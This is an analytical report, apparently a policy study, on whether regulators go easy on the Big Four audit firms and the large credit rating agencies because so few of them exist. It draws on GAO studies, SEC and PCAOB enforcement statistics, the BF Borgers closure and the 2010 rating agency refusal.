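Congress asked GAO for the 2003 study in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Of the large companies that answered GAO's survey, 94% said they would have three or fewer alternatives if they changed auditors, and 88% would not consider a firm outside the Big Four. Yet GAO found no evidence that the small number of firms had weakened price competition. It tested this with a model in which clients cared only about price. The model predicted that the Big Four would audit 64% of the companies in the sample, close to the actual 62.2%, so even a market with strong price competition might have ended up with a few big firms.

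In GAO's survey, 42% of companies said they had too few options for an auditor, but 76% of those that answered a question about remedies preferred to leave the matter to the market. GAO also said it was unclear whether prosecutors had consulted the Justice Department's antitrust specialists before charging Andersen. If they had not, the department removed one of five large firms without asking the officials whose job is to assess such losses.

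GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) reached a similar conclusion with more data. About 60% of large companies now thought competition for their audits was insufficient. Fees had risen sharply, but GAO used a statistical model and attributed the rise to factors other than concentration. Companies cited new auditing rules and higher staff costs. GAO saw "no compelling need to take action", but warned that losing another large firm would further reduce choice and might raise fees.

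Gerakos and Syverson's later finding that Andersen's closure raised fees does not necessarily contradict this, because an increase of a few percent would be hard to detect while new rules were raising fees everywhere.

Smaller audit firms gained market share between the two studies, but only where companies already had plenty of choice. The Big Four's share fell from 44% in 2002 to 22% in 2006 among companies with less than $100 million in revenue, while it stayed at 98% among those with more than $1 billion. More than 70% of the smaller audit firms in GAO's survey were not trying to win large clients. GAO was mostly judging how well the market worked with four firms, so its reassuring answer is weak evidence of what would happen in the months after one of them closed.

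### Why a large bank might have only one candidate

Suppose KPMG closes and a large US bank that it audits has to choose a replacement from the three remaining big firms. PwC runs part of the bank's internal audit, and Deloitte values some of the bank's assets for the accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an auditor from providing either service to a company it audits, because the auditor would end up checking its own work. PwC or Deloitte could give up its contract, but its staff have already produced figures that go into this year's accounts, so it might still be ineligible for a while, leaving EY as the only one of the three that the bank could hire.

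The bank may also doubt that EY knows enough about banking. According to GAO, KPMG and PwC were the only firms that each audited at least a quarter of the assets of US deposit-taking institutions in 2002. Only one or two firms reached that level in 48 of the 49 industries GAO examined. Of the large companies it surveyed, 80% said industry expertise would matter greatly if they had to choose a new auditor. But GAO chose the 25% threshold arbitrarily, and a firm that audits 15% of an industry's assets could surely audit another company in it. Expertise is more a preference than a requirement, and a bank with no other option would probably accept a firm with less of it.

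GAO described a similar case in which a hypothetical oil company needed a new auditor because its current one was due to rotate off. A second firm did the company's internal audit, and a third preferred smaller clients in that industry. The fourth firm would probably know it was the only candidate and could charge more as a result.

Companies can reduce this risk cheaply. Some told GAO in 2008 that they made sure at least one other big firm stayed eligible to audit them, presumably by not hiring it for work that auditors can't do for their clients. Regulators could require the largest banks to do the same. They might also allow short exceptions to the independence rules after an audit firm closes, though this would make the audits somewhat less credible.

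### How the clients of BF Borgers coped

The SEC has shut down a smaller audit firm with far less hesitation. On 3 May 2024 it permanently barred BF Borgers, the auditor of Donald Trump's media company, and called the firm a "sham audit mill". According to Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers with Fraud*, the SEC found that the firm had 369 clients whose filings between January 2021 and June 2023 relied on its work, and that at least 75% of those filings included audits or reviews that broke PCAOB standards. Ho, in *SEC Issues Staff Statement to Assist Companies Affected by Permanent Bar*, reports that the fraud affected more than 1,500 filings and that the firm had just over 110 public audit clients.

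These companies' first-quarter reports were almost due, and Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers* (2024) warned that the companies were unlikely to file on time. The SEC immediately made some allowances. A company that changes auditors normally has to report the change and get the old auditor's response, but BF Borgers could no longer give one. Its clients could instead state that their former auditor was not allowed to practise before the SEC.

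More than two weeks later, the SEC also extended the deadline for quarterly reports. Companies that warn investors of a late report normally get five more days. The SEC added 25 days for BF Borgers' clients that had filed this warning on time, partly because new auditors might need to review earlier quarters as well, according to CFO Brew's *SEC creates special filing extension for clients of sham audit mill* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *SEC Gives Former BF Borger Clients More Time to File Reports* (2024) reported that the SEC acknowledged there was "a finite number of qualified replacement accountants".

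Other small firms took on most of the work. The six firms that gained the most SEC clients in the second quarter of 2024 all picked up some from BF Borgers, according to Accounting Today's *Collapse of BF Borgers unleashes flood of new SEC audit clients*. Accounting Today's *Bush & Associates, KPMG take top spots for new SEC clients* shows that ten firms took 88 former BF Borgers clients over the whole year. Michael Gillespie & Associates took 15, Bush & Associates 14 and Boladale Lawal 12. The clients moved quickly, but that does not guarantee that the new audits were good, because fifteen new clients in a year is a lot for a small audit firm.

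The SEC closed BF Borgers at the worst time of year, and most of its clients still found a replacement. But small companies like these can choose from many auditors, and each of the Big Four had more than a thousand US public clients in 2006, about ten times as many as BF Borgers had when it closed. Closing a firm for bad audits would also create more work than Andersen's closure did. The SEC kept accepting Andersen's audits under certain conditions, but BF Borgers' clients needed another firm to redo any of its work that they wanted to use in new filings.

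### Ways to make a closure less harmful

In the earlier deterrence model, halving the harm from a firm's exit was enough to make a strong sanction credible. Several measures might reduce that harm, but few exist in law.

| Measure | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Extra time to file accounts | Five days under normal SEC rules; the SEC allowed more in 2002 and 2024 |
| Contingency plans and living wills | GAO raised contingency plans in 2003; UK bodies called for both types in 2010 |
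| Orderly transfer of clients and staff | Misuzu did this in 2007, as part of its own closure |
| Temporary administrator | An idea; no regulator used one in the cases above |
| Liability caps | Law in five EU countries by 2008; no general cap in the United States |

Extra time is the easiest of these to provide, because the SEC can grant it within days. It gives companies longer to look for an auditor but does not help a company that has no eligible auditor to choose. Investors also go longer without reliable accounts, which could be dangerous if a fraud has just come to light.

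In 2003, GAO suggested that agencies might develop contingency plans for losing one of the Big Four. It also told them to weigh their worries about a firm's survival against the moral hazard of firms believing they are "too few to fail". Progress seems to have been slow. When asked in 2005 what the authorities would do if another global network failed, William McDonough, the first chairman of the PCAOB, answered, "None of us has a clue." By 2008, GAO reported that the SEC, the PCAOB and the Justice Department were prepared to take various actions to limit the disruption, which falls short of having a plan that firms and clients know about in advance.

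A temporary administrator would take charge of a failing firm and keep its audits going while clients looked for replacements. The administrator would have more power than the monitor that prosecutors imposed on KPMG, who checked the firm's reforms but did not run its business. An administrator could help most during the reporting season, when a few more weeks of work would let many clients publish their accounts, but could do little if the firm's auditors left.

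Liability caps would limit how much a court could make an auditor pay. They would make a firm less likely to close but would not reduce the harm if it did, and they would not have saved Andersen from a criminal charge. According to Ascher, five EU countries already had caps in law in 2008, and five more let auditors agree limits with their clients. The European Commission had also recommended that all member states limit liability in some way. US law already offered some protection through proportionate liability, under which an auditor pays only for its own share of the blame.

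Audit firms do face claims large enough to threaten their survival. Deloitte settled a $7 billion claim over a failed mortgage company for an undisclosed amount, and PwC faced three trials with multibillion-dollar claims within 18 months. But liability caps would leave fraud victims without full compensation, as Ascher pointed out, and give auditors less reason to be careful. If regulators are reluctant to close large firms, lawsuits are one of the few serious threats left, so the harm from caps seems to outweigh the benefit.

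### Whether partners would stay for a rescue

Regulators might prefer rescuing a firm to managing its closure. In a commentary in McKenna's newsletter, she and James Peterson, a former in-house lawyer at Andersen, doubt that a rescue could work. Peterson argues that partners are free to leave and will protect their own interests under enough stress. They also have little money in the firm to protect, because audit partnerships keep little cash, partly for tax reasons and partly because it would attract lawsuits. A rescue would therefore have to draw on the partners' future earnings, and partners with loyal clients could take those clients to another firm.

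Peterson has tried to calculate when this would happen. He took a 2006 study by the consultancy London Economics of how much income UK partners would give up to save their firm, and applied it to the Big Four's 2011 accounts. Chicago Booth Review reports that the breaking point could be as low as $2.2 billion for a whole network, or $675 million for its business in the Americas. These figures are close to Eric Talley's and equally speculative, since they depend on what partners say or assume they would do in a crisis most have never experienced.

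Andersen's partners and staff left in large numbers after the firm was indicted, but most of ChuoAoyama's partners stayed through its suspension, and KPMG's stayed after a $456 million settlement. Partners seem more likely to leave when they expect the firm to lose its right to audit than when they expect a bad year or two. They might therefore stay through a rescue if regulators promised early that the firm could keep its licence, but every other firm would then take its own licence to be safe. Moving whole audit teams to other firms would spare partners from giving up years of income to save a damaged firm.

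## Whether regulators treat the largest audit firms more gently

Between 1996 and 2009, the SEC charged the auditor in 42% of its cases over false company accounts when the auditor was a smaller firm, but in only 10% when it was one of the largest. This gap is the best evidence that regulators hold back from punishing the largest firms (premise 5). But the gap was about as wide before Andersen's collapse as after it, and more recent swings in enforcement have followed changes of leadership while the number of large firms stayed at four. There is little direct evidence that large firms take less care because they expect leniency (premise 6).

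### Whom the SEC charged

*The SEC's Enforcement Record against Auditors* (Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal, 2018) covers 533 enforcement actions over misreported accounts for which the researchers could identify the company's auditor. In 93 of them, or 17%, the SEC also charged the audit firm, one or more of its partners, or both. The paper compares the largest firms (six in 1996, four by the end of the study period) with all the others, both in these actions and in class actions, in which investors sue over misreported accounts.

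| | Largest firms | Smaller firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEC actions over a client's accounts | 414 | 119 |
| Auditor also charged | 43 (10%) | 50 (42%) |
| Auditor charged, up to July 2002 | 22 of 143 (15%) | 35 of 67 (52%) |
| Auditor charged, after July 2002 | 21 of 271 (8%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
| Audit firm itself charged | 13 (3%) | 16 (13%) |
| Class actions that named the auditor | 103 of 540 (19%) | 18 of 63 (29%) |

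The SEC's misreporting cases don't show that the largest audit firms' clients misreport less often. These firms did 73% of the audits in a standard database of listed companies and 78% of those in the SEC's cases. However, the SEC may look harder at big companies, which would hide a real difference in quality.

Kedia and colleagues then controlled for how serious each case was, based on how long the misreporting lasted, whether the company had to restate its accounts, whether investors sued, and whether the SEC took the company to court. The SEC was still significantly less likely to charge a large audit firm. Also controlling for the company's size, debt and profits cut the sample to 369 cases but barely changed the result.

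The rows for the two periods are the most useful for premise 5. The second period begins on 30 July 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law, six weeks after Andersen's conviction. The SEC charged large firms at 29% of the rate for smaller firms before that date and 27% afterwards, and the researchers found no significant change in their regression either. If fear of losing another firm were the main reason for the gap, the gap should have widened once only four large firms were left. But the SEC charged only 36 auditors in the second period, so a modest change could easily go undetected.

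### How the SEC punished them

The SEC charged only partners in 69% of the 93 cases and only the firm in 5%. This apparent leniency toward firms was similar for large auditors and others. The SEC charged the firm in 30% of the cases involving large auditors and 32% of the rest. A difference appears only after controlling for the type and seriousness of the violation, and the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.08).

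Charging partners isn't necessarily lenient. A ban can end a partner's career as an auditor without harming colleagues and clients who did nothing wrong. But charging partners also lets a firm blame a few individuals. Stephen Cutler, then head of enforcement at the SEC, argued in 2002 that the causes of a defective audit may lie in the firm's culture, training and supervision.

The SEC also used administrative proceedings alone in 78% of its cases against auditors, compared with 15% of its cases against the companies. These proceedings are quicker and attract less publicity than a court case. The share of cases handled this way did not differ significantly between large and small auditors.

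There is some evidence that auditors from large firms received milder penalties. In administrative cases, the SEC censured, or formally reprimanded, 15 of 42 auditors from large firms but only 4 of 50 from smaller ones. Auditors from smaller firms more often received a permanent ban or a cease-and-desist order, which requires them to stop breaking the rules. Kedia and colleagues gave three points for a ban or suspension, two for a cease-and-desist order and one for a censure, and found that large-firm auditors scored significantly lower when they controlled for other factors.

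This result is less convincing than the gap in charging rates because the score counts a short suspension the same as a permanent ban. It also leaves out promises to pay money or reform procedures, both of which the SEC obtained more often from large firms.

### Other explanations for the gap

Investors' lawyers, by contrast, were about equally likely to sue large and small audit firms, after controls. They named the auditor in 121 of 603 class actions. This suggests that some of the large firms' audits were poor enough for someone to make a case against them. But lawyers have reason to sue a large firm even on weaker evidence, because it can pay more. The legal tests also differ, since the SEC can act on negligence while investors must show at least recklessness.

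Kedia and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive not definitive" and offer innocent explanations. Large firms may do better audits, which are easier to defend in an investigation even if the client's accounts were false. They also have in-house legal departments and can hire the best outside lawyers, so the SEC may charge them only when it is fairly certain of winning. The researchers also could not see private investigations that ended without a charge.

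A less innocent explanation is the revolving door between the SEC and the firms. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that of 131 employers, Deloitte and EY were the second and third most frequent recruiters of former SEC staff between 2006 and 2010. SEC staff who hope to work for a firm may be reluctant to antagonise it, which would be a form of regulatory capture. The researchers had too few cases per firm to test this explanation, and they could not directly test whether the SEC considered the firms too big to fail.

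They also found that audit firms did not lose a significant number of clients after the SEC charged the firms or their partners, which makes fear of collapse a less likely motive for leniency. The clients that left large firms were less profitable than those that stayed, and smaller, with average assets of $2.2 billion compared with $4.4 billion. If SEC officials knew how little harm their usual charges did, they had no need to spare large firms to keep them open. Large firms' better legal defence seems at least as likely an explanation, because a regulator with a limited budget would drop its weaker cases against well-defended firms.

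### PCAOB and UK penalties by firm size

The PCAOB's early record fits premise 5 better. Between May 2005 and September 2009 it brought 26 cases, five of them involving the Big Four. It revoked the registrations of 13 firms, all smaller ones, and imposed fines in three cases, all involving the Big Four. The PCAOB may have closed only firms it could spare and fined the others, or it may have found its worst cases among small firms. Five large-firm cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

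*2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors* (Forman and Karageorge, 2026) gives more recent figures for the SEC and the PCAOB. It groups the Big Four with two other global networks, BDO and Grant Thornton, so the figures do not isolate the firms that are hardest to replace.

| | 2018–2021, yearly average | 2022–2024, yearly average | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCAOB actions against auditors | 23 | 46 | 37 |
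| SEC actions against auditors | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| PCAOB penalties | $1.5m | $22.3m | $17.7m |
| SEC penalties | $19.0m | $51.8m | $0.2m |
| Share of actions involving the six networks | 36% | 28% | 44% |

The six networks and their staff paid 91% of all penalties in 2025. The largest fine on one of them was $3 million, and the largest on anyone else was $500,000, so the PCAOB was willing to fine large networks. But 93% of the money came from outside the United States. All the American auditors that the two regulators fined that year paid a total of about $1.3 million. The Big Four's US firms, whose closure would do the most harm to US markets, therefore paid very little. This may simply be because the PCAOB found more cheating on training exams abroad.

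There is less evidence from the UK. In 2023 the FRC fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of Carillion. This was the FRC's largest fine at the time, but it was less than 1% of KPMG UK's yearly revenue. To show that the FRC is gentler on the Big Four, one would have to compare its fines on large and small firms for similar failures, as a share of each firm's income.

### The record fines against revenue

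Forman and Karageorge list seven penalties of $10 million or more between 2018 and 2025, five of them against members of the six networks. The largest was the $100 million that EY paid the SEC in 2022 because EY staff had cheated on ethics exams and the firm had withheld evidence of the cheating from investigators. The PCAOB's largest penalty is the $25 million it imposed in 2024 on KPMG's Dutch firm, also for cheating on exams and making false statements to investigators.

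EY's fine was about 0.2% of its 2022 worldwide revenue of about $45 billion, or roughly 0.5% of the revenue of the US firm that paid it. KPMG's Dutch firm earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so its smaller fine was probably several per cent of its revenue. Relative to revenue, KPMG's punishment was therefore heavier, and perhaps comparable to China's penalties on PwC over Evergrande, which were 5.6% of the revenue of PwC's Chinese firm.

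Neither fine came close to threatening a global network. EY's $100 million fine was less than a quarter of what KPMG paid in 2005 and survived. The SEC could probably have fined EY several times as much without much risk of closing it, so a well-founded fear of losing the firm probably doesn't explain why the fine wasn't larger.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB's toughest period began in January 2022, when Erica Williams became its chair. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* reports that penalties during her three and a half years totalled $84 million, three-quarters of all penalties since the board's creation. She also used "sweeps", in which the PCAOB investigated many firms at once for the same offence.

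Williams resigned in July 2025 at the request of Paul Atkins, the SEC's new chairman and a longtime critic of the PCAOB. By then the House of Representatives had voted to abolish the board, though the provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. Before she left, the PCAOB had brought 31 of its 37 cases for the year and imposed 98% of its penalties. The SEC brought only two cases against auditors in 2025, neither against a firm. Accounting Today's *SEC and PCAOB enforcement falls sharply* reports that SEC accounting and auditing cases fell 68% from 2024, according to a separate count by Cornerstone.

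In February 2026 Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY partner with about four decades at the firm, became the PCAOB's chair. The board's 2026 budget cut enforcement funding by 15%. By the end of March it had announced no enforcement cases under Logothetis, according to King & Spalding's *The SEC's New SOX Group* (2026).

The PCAOB also began to relax its rules. In June it proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It restricted the naming of audit clients in settled cases (Gibson Dunn, *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026*, 2026). In August it announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

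Meanwhile the SEC was preparing to take over some of the work. In March 2026 it advertised jobs in a "SOX Group" (named after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act) that would investigate auditors. In August it announced a Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit to pursue accounting fraud and misconduct by auditors (Cohn 2026, *SEC creates accounting unit in Enforcement*). The unit's head, Timothy Zimmerman, was previously deputy general counsel of the accounting firm RSM US (Parker Poe 2026).

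The law firm King & Spalding expected the SOX Group to increase SEC investigations but to concentrate on the worst offenders, "not necessarily professionals at the largest, most sophisticated firms". If that is right, the gap that Kedia and colleagues found could persist even if nobody at the SEC worries about losing an audit firm.

In November 2026 the PCAOB revoked the registrations of 97 audit firms, the largest mass revocation in its history (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). Registered firms may have few listed clients or none, so this number alone doesn't show that the board has become strict again. Five days later, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the board would have separate enforcement units for global networks and for firms outside them. Separate staff might help the PCAOB build more expertise on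 the largest firms, but might also lead it to apply different standards to them.

### Politics, budgets and the number of firms

The number of large audit firms can't explain these swings, because there were four throughout. The PCAOB was imposing little more than $1 million a year in penalties in 2018, and it imposed a record $35.7 million in 2024.

Enforcement also fell against companies that nobody considers too few to fail. The SEC had brought 20 cases over companies' accounts and audits in 2025 by early December, compared with an average of 79 a year since 2017, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Earnings Fraud, Auditor Liability Cases Plunge Under Trump* (2025). Such cases usually decline in the first year of a new administration, while officials settle in. They fell by nearly a third in 2017, but were on course to fall by more than two-thirds in 2025.

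Several other problems made the 2025 fall steeper. The SEC had lost 15% of its staff by June, and a government shutdown stopped much of its work for 43 days in the autumn. The Supreme Court had also ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* in 2024 that the SEC could not use its own judges to impose fines for securities fraud, which pushed more cases into slower and costlier federal courts.

At the PCAOB, a change of priorities seems to have mattered more than its budget. The board still had its 2025 budget in the months after Williams left, but it imposed almost no penalties. In December William Ryan, its acting head of enforcement, said that charging decisions took account of the "real-world consequences" for those involved, especially when an individual might be liable and the case was close. This is a kind of leniency, but it has little to do with the supply of auditors.

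Regulators have been lenient with smaller firms too. In March 2026 the SEC settled a case against EisnerAmper, which is outside the six networks, with a censure and promises of reform but no fine, because the firm had already corrected its problems.

The shortage of large firms could still limit how far a strict regulator will go. Even under Williams, the Big Four's US firms could easily survive their penalties. In terms of the earlier deterrence model, politics may decide how heavily regulators fine the firms, while fear of losing one may stop them from revoking its registration. Enforcement figures can't show whether this is true, because they don't include sanctions regulators considered and rejected. A better test would be how regulators respond when a Big Four firm commits an offence for which a small firm would clearly lose its registration.

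### Whether leniency makes firms careless

KPMG's settlement in August 2005 is hard to use as a natural experiment. If it led large firms to expect protection, their audits should have got worse afterwards. But all four firms could draw the same lesson, so comparing KPMG with the other three would not reveal the effect. Comparing the Big Four with smaller firms is not much better, because the PCAOB had only recently begun inspecting auditors and the financial crisis followed soon after.

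Recent inspection results do not settle the question either. In August 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reported better results at the six largest US firms. The inspections took place in 2025, so they mostly covered work done before the fall in enforcement could have had much effect. The earlier record fines might have led to the improvement, or inspectors might have become less strict.

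Cheating on exams is a more worrying sign. The SEC fined KPMG's US firm $50 million in 2019, partly because audit staff had shared answers to internal training tests. Every network then had reason to check its own exams, but EY's record fine in 2022 and the Dutch one in 2024 were for similar misconduct. In 2025 the PCAOB fined five firms $1 million or more, and four of those cases involved shared answers. These cases suggest that large fines on one firm do not quickly change behaviour at others, but they do not prove it, because some of the cheating predated the KPMG fine.

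In Kedia and colleagues' data, when the SEC took action over the accounts of a large audit firm's client, it charged the firm itself only 3% of the time. Even if every such charge had led to a $100 million fine, the expected cost would have been about $3 million per case, which is probably less than a big client pays in audit fees over a few years. A firm could reasonably treat that as a minor cost even if it didn't believe the large firms were too few to fail.

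Penalties on individual auditors might make up for this, since auditors decide how carefully to work. Ho's *What Are the Consequences of Auditors Subject to Regulatory Enforcement Actions?* describes a study of 465 auditors whom the SEC or PCAOB sanctioned between 2003 and 2019. About 90% received a suspension or ban, but many of the suspensions lasted two years or less. Most paid no fine, and the fines regulators imposed came to only 7% or 8% of a partner's yearly income.

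A year later, 26% of the sanctioned Big Four auditors still worked for the same firm, compared with 43% of those at smaller firms. By contrast, other research found that 95% of corporate executives lost their jobs after SEC accounting cases. Most of those who left the Big Four moved to finance or accounting jobs in private companies, often at a senior level. The researchers found no strong link between the severity of the misconduct and whether an auditor left.

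These consequences seem too mild to frighten many partners, but smaller firms, which have no special protection from closure, faced even milder ones. Audit quality does not fit premise 6 either, since the Big Four did much better than BDO and Grant Thornton in the PCAOB's 2025 inspections. Smaller firms may have weaker staff or riskier clients, so this does not show that the Big Four are free of moral hazard. But low penalties and a small chance of being caught could make any audit firm careless, even in a market with dozens of large competitors.

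## Enforcement against the three large rating agencies

In July 2010 the three large rating agencies refused to accept a legal liability that Congress had just placed on them, and the SEC gave way within a day. No regulator of auditors has yielded so openly. But the SEC feared that the agencies would withhold their ratings, not that one would close, so the episode fits only part of the too-few-to-fail argument. Prosecutors later made S&P and Moody's each pay about a quarter of a year's revenue, far more than large audit firms usually pay, and neither agency lost its place in the market.

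### The refusal of July 2010

A company that sells securities to the American public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue any expert named in it, such as the auditor, if the expert's part is misleading. The expert has to prove that it took reasonable care, so investors don't have to prove that it was careless. In return, the company needs the expert's written consent to name it.

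From 1982, SEC Rule 436(g) exempted SEC-recognised rating agencies (NRSROs) from this liability. In October 2009 the SEC asked for views on ending the exemption. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (2011), five of the eleven published replies came from employees and consultants of S&P, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS. They opposed the change and said agencies might refuse consent. Large investors such as CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund, supported the change.

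Congress then settled the question in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law after the financial crisis. It repealed the exemption and declared that rating agencies should face the same standards of liability as auditors. Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010) and the Massachusetts office describe what followed:

- 15–20 July 2010: Moody's, S&P and DBRS announced in turn that they would not let issuers put their ratings in registration statements. Fitch took the same position.
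- 21 July: President Obama signed the act.
- 22 July: The repeal took effect. Another SEC rule, Regulation AB, still required the prospectus for an asset-backed security (a bond that pays investors from a pool of loans) to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. Issuers could not include the rating without the agency's consent and could not lawfully leave it out. Ford's lending arm had to halt a $1.082 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans, and wrote to the SEC.
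- Later that day: SEC staff replied with a "no-action letter", promising not to recommend enforcement against issuers that left the ratings out. The promise was to last six months.
- 23 November: The staff extended it "pending further notice".

Ford went ahead with its sale after the first letter, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

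The stoppage was narrower than Marketplace's *Unintended consequences* (2010) suggested when it reported that a $1.4 trillion market had essentially shut down. Cross, speaking for the SEC division that issued the letter, said in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (2010) that few issuers were using the public market at the time and that ordinary corporate bonds were largely unaffected. The Massachusetts office says public offerings stopped for one day. Issuers could also sell to large institutions in the private "144A" market, where section 11 does not apply.

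### Why the SEC gave way

Manns, in *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform*, calls the dispute a "high-stakes game of chicken" in which the SEC "blinked first". In their second letter, the SEC staff acknowledged that the agencies were still refusing and that public offerings could not continue without the extension (SEC, 2010). The staff also valued the protection that registration gives investors, who would have lost it if issuers had moved to the private market.

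The Massachusetts office thought the SEC had three better options: waiting for the agencies to set a price for the extra risk, recognising new agencies willing to accept it, or changing the disclosure rule through a formal process. New agencies could not have won investors' trust in a few weeks, and a formal rule change would have made the same concession more slowly. Only waiting would have really tested the agencies' resolve, but the SEC would have had to tolerate a frozen market for an unknown time, less than two years after the worst of the financial crisis.

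The agencies had a serious argument too. Fitch said ratings contain predictions, which nobody can verify as facts when the agency makes them. Many ratings could also fail together. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an agency rating a $1 billion bond faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of having to pay out $100 million. The expected cost is $100,000, which the agency could add to its fee. But if a housing crash ruins hundreds of such bonds at once, the payouts fall in the same year and the fees could not cover them. Manns puts write-downs and losses from the subprime mortgage crisis above $1 trillion, while S&P's parent company had about $5 billion in revenue in 2014.

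Auditors have long operated under section 11. The Massachusetts office cites a standard legal treatise which found that section 11 produced no substantial recovery for 30 years, despite predictions that it would stifle business. An audit firm that refused consent would lose much of its business, because a company cannot register its securities without audited accounts. By contrast, the rating agencies lost almost nothing by refusing once the SEC had acted, because they kept rating the same bonds for the same clients and only the prospectus changed.

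The small number of agencies probably helped them. An investor told Structured Credit Investor that legislators had probably hoped one agency would "break ranks". An agency that consented alone could have taken all the public business, but none had much reason to consent if it expected the SEC to back down. More agencies might not have changed this, since a small agency could afford the liability even less than S&P could.

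The episode supports the first two premises of the argument, that clients need the service and that few firms can supply it. It is weaker evidence that regulators hold back from punishing firms (premise 5), because the SEC was not deciding on a punishment and nobody expected an agency to close.

### A temporary promise that still stands

The first letter answered one car lender's question, but it relaxed the rule for every issuer of asset-backed securities. The Massachusetts office objected that a staff letter does not change the law, so issuers were still breaking Regulation AB even though the SEC had promised not to act. A House committee voted in 2011 to restore the agencies' exemption by statute, but Congress never did. In January 2022, ten organisations and individuals wrote to the SEC asking it to reverse its position and hold agencies liable for false ratings (Americans for Financial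 Reform, 2022).

The position had not changed by December 2025, when SIFMA (2025), a trade association for securities firms and asset managers, told the SEC that Regulation AB still required issuers to identify the agencies, but that no public deal had named one since the repeal. SIFMA considered the requirement outdated and wanted it revised. The SEC was then reviewing some of its disclosure rules for these securities, and by April 2026 its officials had held a number of meetings with industry groups, according to *Trade Groups Press SEC for Relief From ABS Disclosures* (Ivey, 2026). If the SEC drops the requirement, the staff's promise will become a permanent rule.

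### Excluding Egan-Jones and S&P from part of the market

In January 2013 Egan-Jones lost its registrations for asset-backed and government securities. In its 2008 application, it had told the SEC that it had 150 ratings of asset-backed issuers and 50 of governments outstanding, and had issued such ratings since 1995. The SEC's *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars* (2013) says the firm had issued none before it applied. The SEC also found that the firm had broken rules on record-keeping and conflicts of interest. Egan-Jones settled without admitting or denying the findings.

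Two years later, S&P became the first large agency to face an SEC enforcement action. The case concerned "conduit fusion" bonds, a kind of commercial mortgage bond. In 2011 S&P told investors it was using one method to rate these bonds but used a more lenient one on six deals. The choice of method affected a property's debt service coverage ratio, which is its income divided by its loan payments. A property with $1.2 million in income and $1 million in payments has a ratio of 1.2. If the agency assumes payments of $900,000, the same property's ratio rises to 1.33 and the loan looks safer.

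Issuers stopped using S&P for these bonds in late 2011. To win the business back, S&P published a misleading study claiming that bonds rated under its new criteria could survive another Great Depression. The study's original author complained that colleagues had turned it into a "sales pitch", according to the SEC (2015). A separate order found that S&P had departed from its published assumptions when monitoring older ratings of home mortgage bonds. S&P paid the SEC more than $58 million and two states another $19 million, and agreed not to rate conduit fusion bonds for a year. NYU's *Standard & Poor's Ratings Services* breaks down the main order into a $35 million penalty, $6.2 million in repaid gains and $0.8 million in interest.

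| | Egan-Jones, 2013 | S&P, January 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main offence | False statements about its experience | Misleading investors about its methods |
| Part of the market closed to it | All asset-backed and government securities | One type of commercial mortgage bond |
| Minimum exclusion | 18 months | One year |
| How it could return | By applying to the SEC | Automatically |

The difference in conduct explains part of this. Egan-Jones had not met the requirements for the two registrations when it obtained them, so it made sense to revoke them and make it reapply. Nobody doubted that S&P had enough experience. But S&P's misconduct seems worse for investors, because it affected ratings on real bonds and the SEC found fraud. The SEC could have removed S&P from the whole asset-backed market, but it chose a small part where S&P had offended and where issuers had already managed without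 it. A regulator worried about losing S&P would have made the same choice, but so would one that only wanted the punishment to match the offence.

The automatic return is harder to explain by conduct. Egan-Jones's "18-month" exclusion has lasted almost 14 years. The firm did not reapply until October 2025, and the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026) questioned when Egan-Jones had begun issuing the relevant ratings and whether its institutional customers' certificates were valid. The SEC rejected the application in August 2026.

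Egan-Jones has survived, partly because the order did not stop it from issuing ratings. *SEC settles with Egan-Jones over gov't ratings* (Associated Press, 2013) reports an executive's statement that the firm could still rate the excluded securities, but without SEC recognition. The firm also kept its corporate registrations and found a new market in private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers without a bank. *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (Alternative Credit Investor, 2026) reports that it rated more than 3,000 private credit deals in 2025 with about 20 analysts, or roughly 150 deals per analyst.

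This growth has brought new scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) reported that SEC lawyers were examining whether senior executives had let commercial interests influence ratings. The SEC has not accused the firm of wrongdoing in that investigation. Bermuda's financial regulator has also removed Egan-Jones from its list of recognised agencies.

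### The settlements over mortgage ratings

The largest penalties came from prosecutors. In February 2013 the Department of Justice sued S&P, accusing it of inflating ratings of mortgage-related securities to win business before the financial crisis. Manns notes that the department relied on an anti-fraud provision in a 1989 banking law that nobody had used against a rating agency before. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. In January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay $864 million to the department, 21 states and the District of Columbia over similar ratings.

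These sums look very different from an audit regulator's fines when one compares them with revenue:

| Firm and year of penalty | Amount | Approximate share of yearly revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P, 2015 (prosecutors and states) | $1.375bn | 27% of its parent company's |
| Moody's, 2017 (prosecutors and states) | $864m | 24% |
| EY, 2022 (exam cheating) | $100m | 0.5% of the US firm's |
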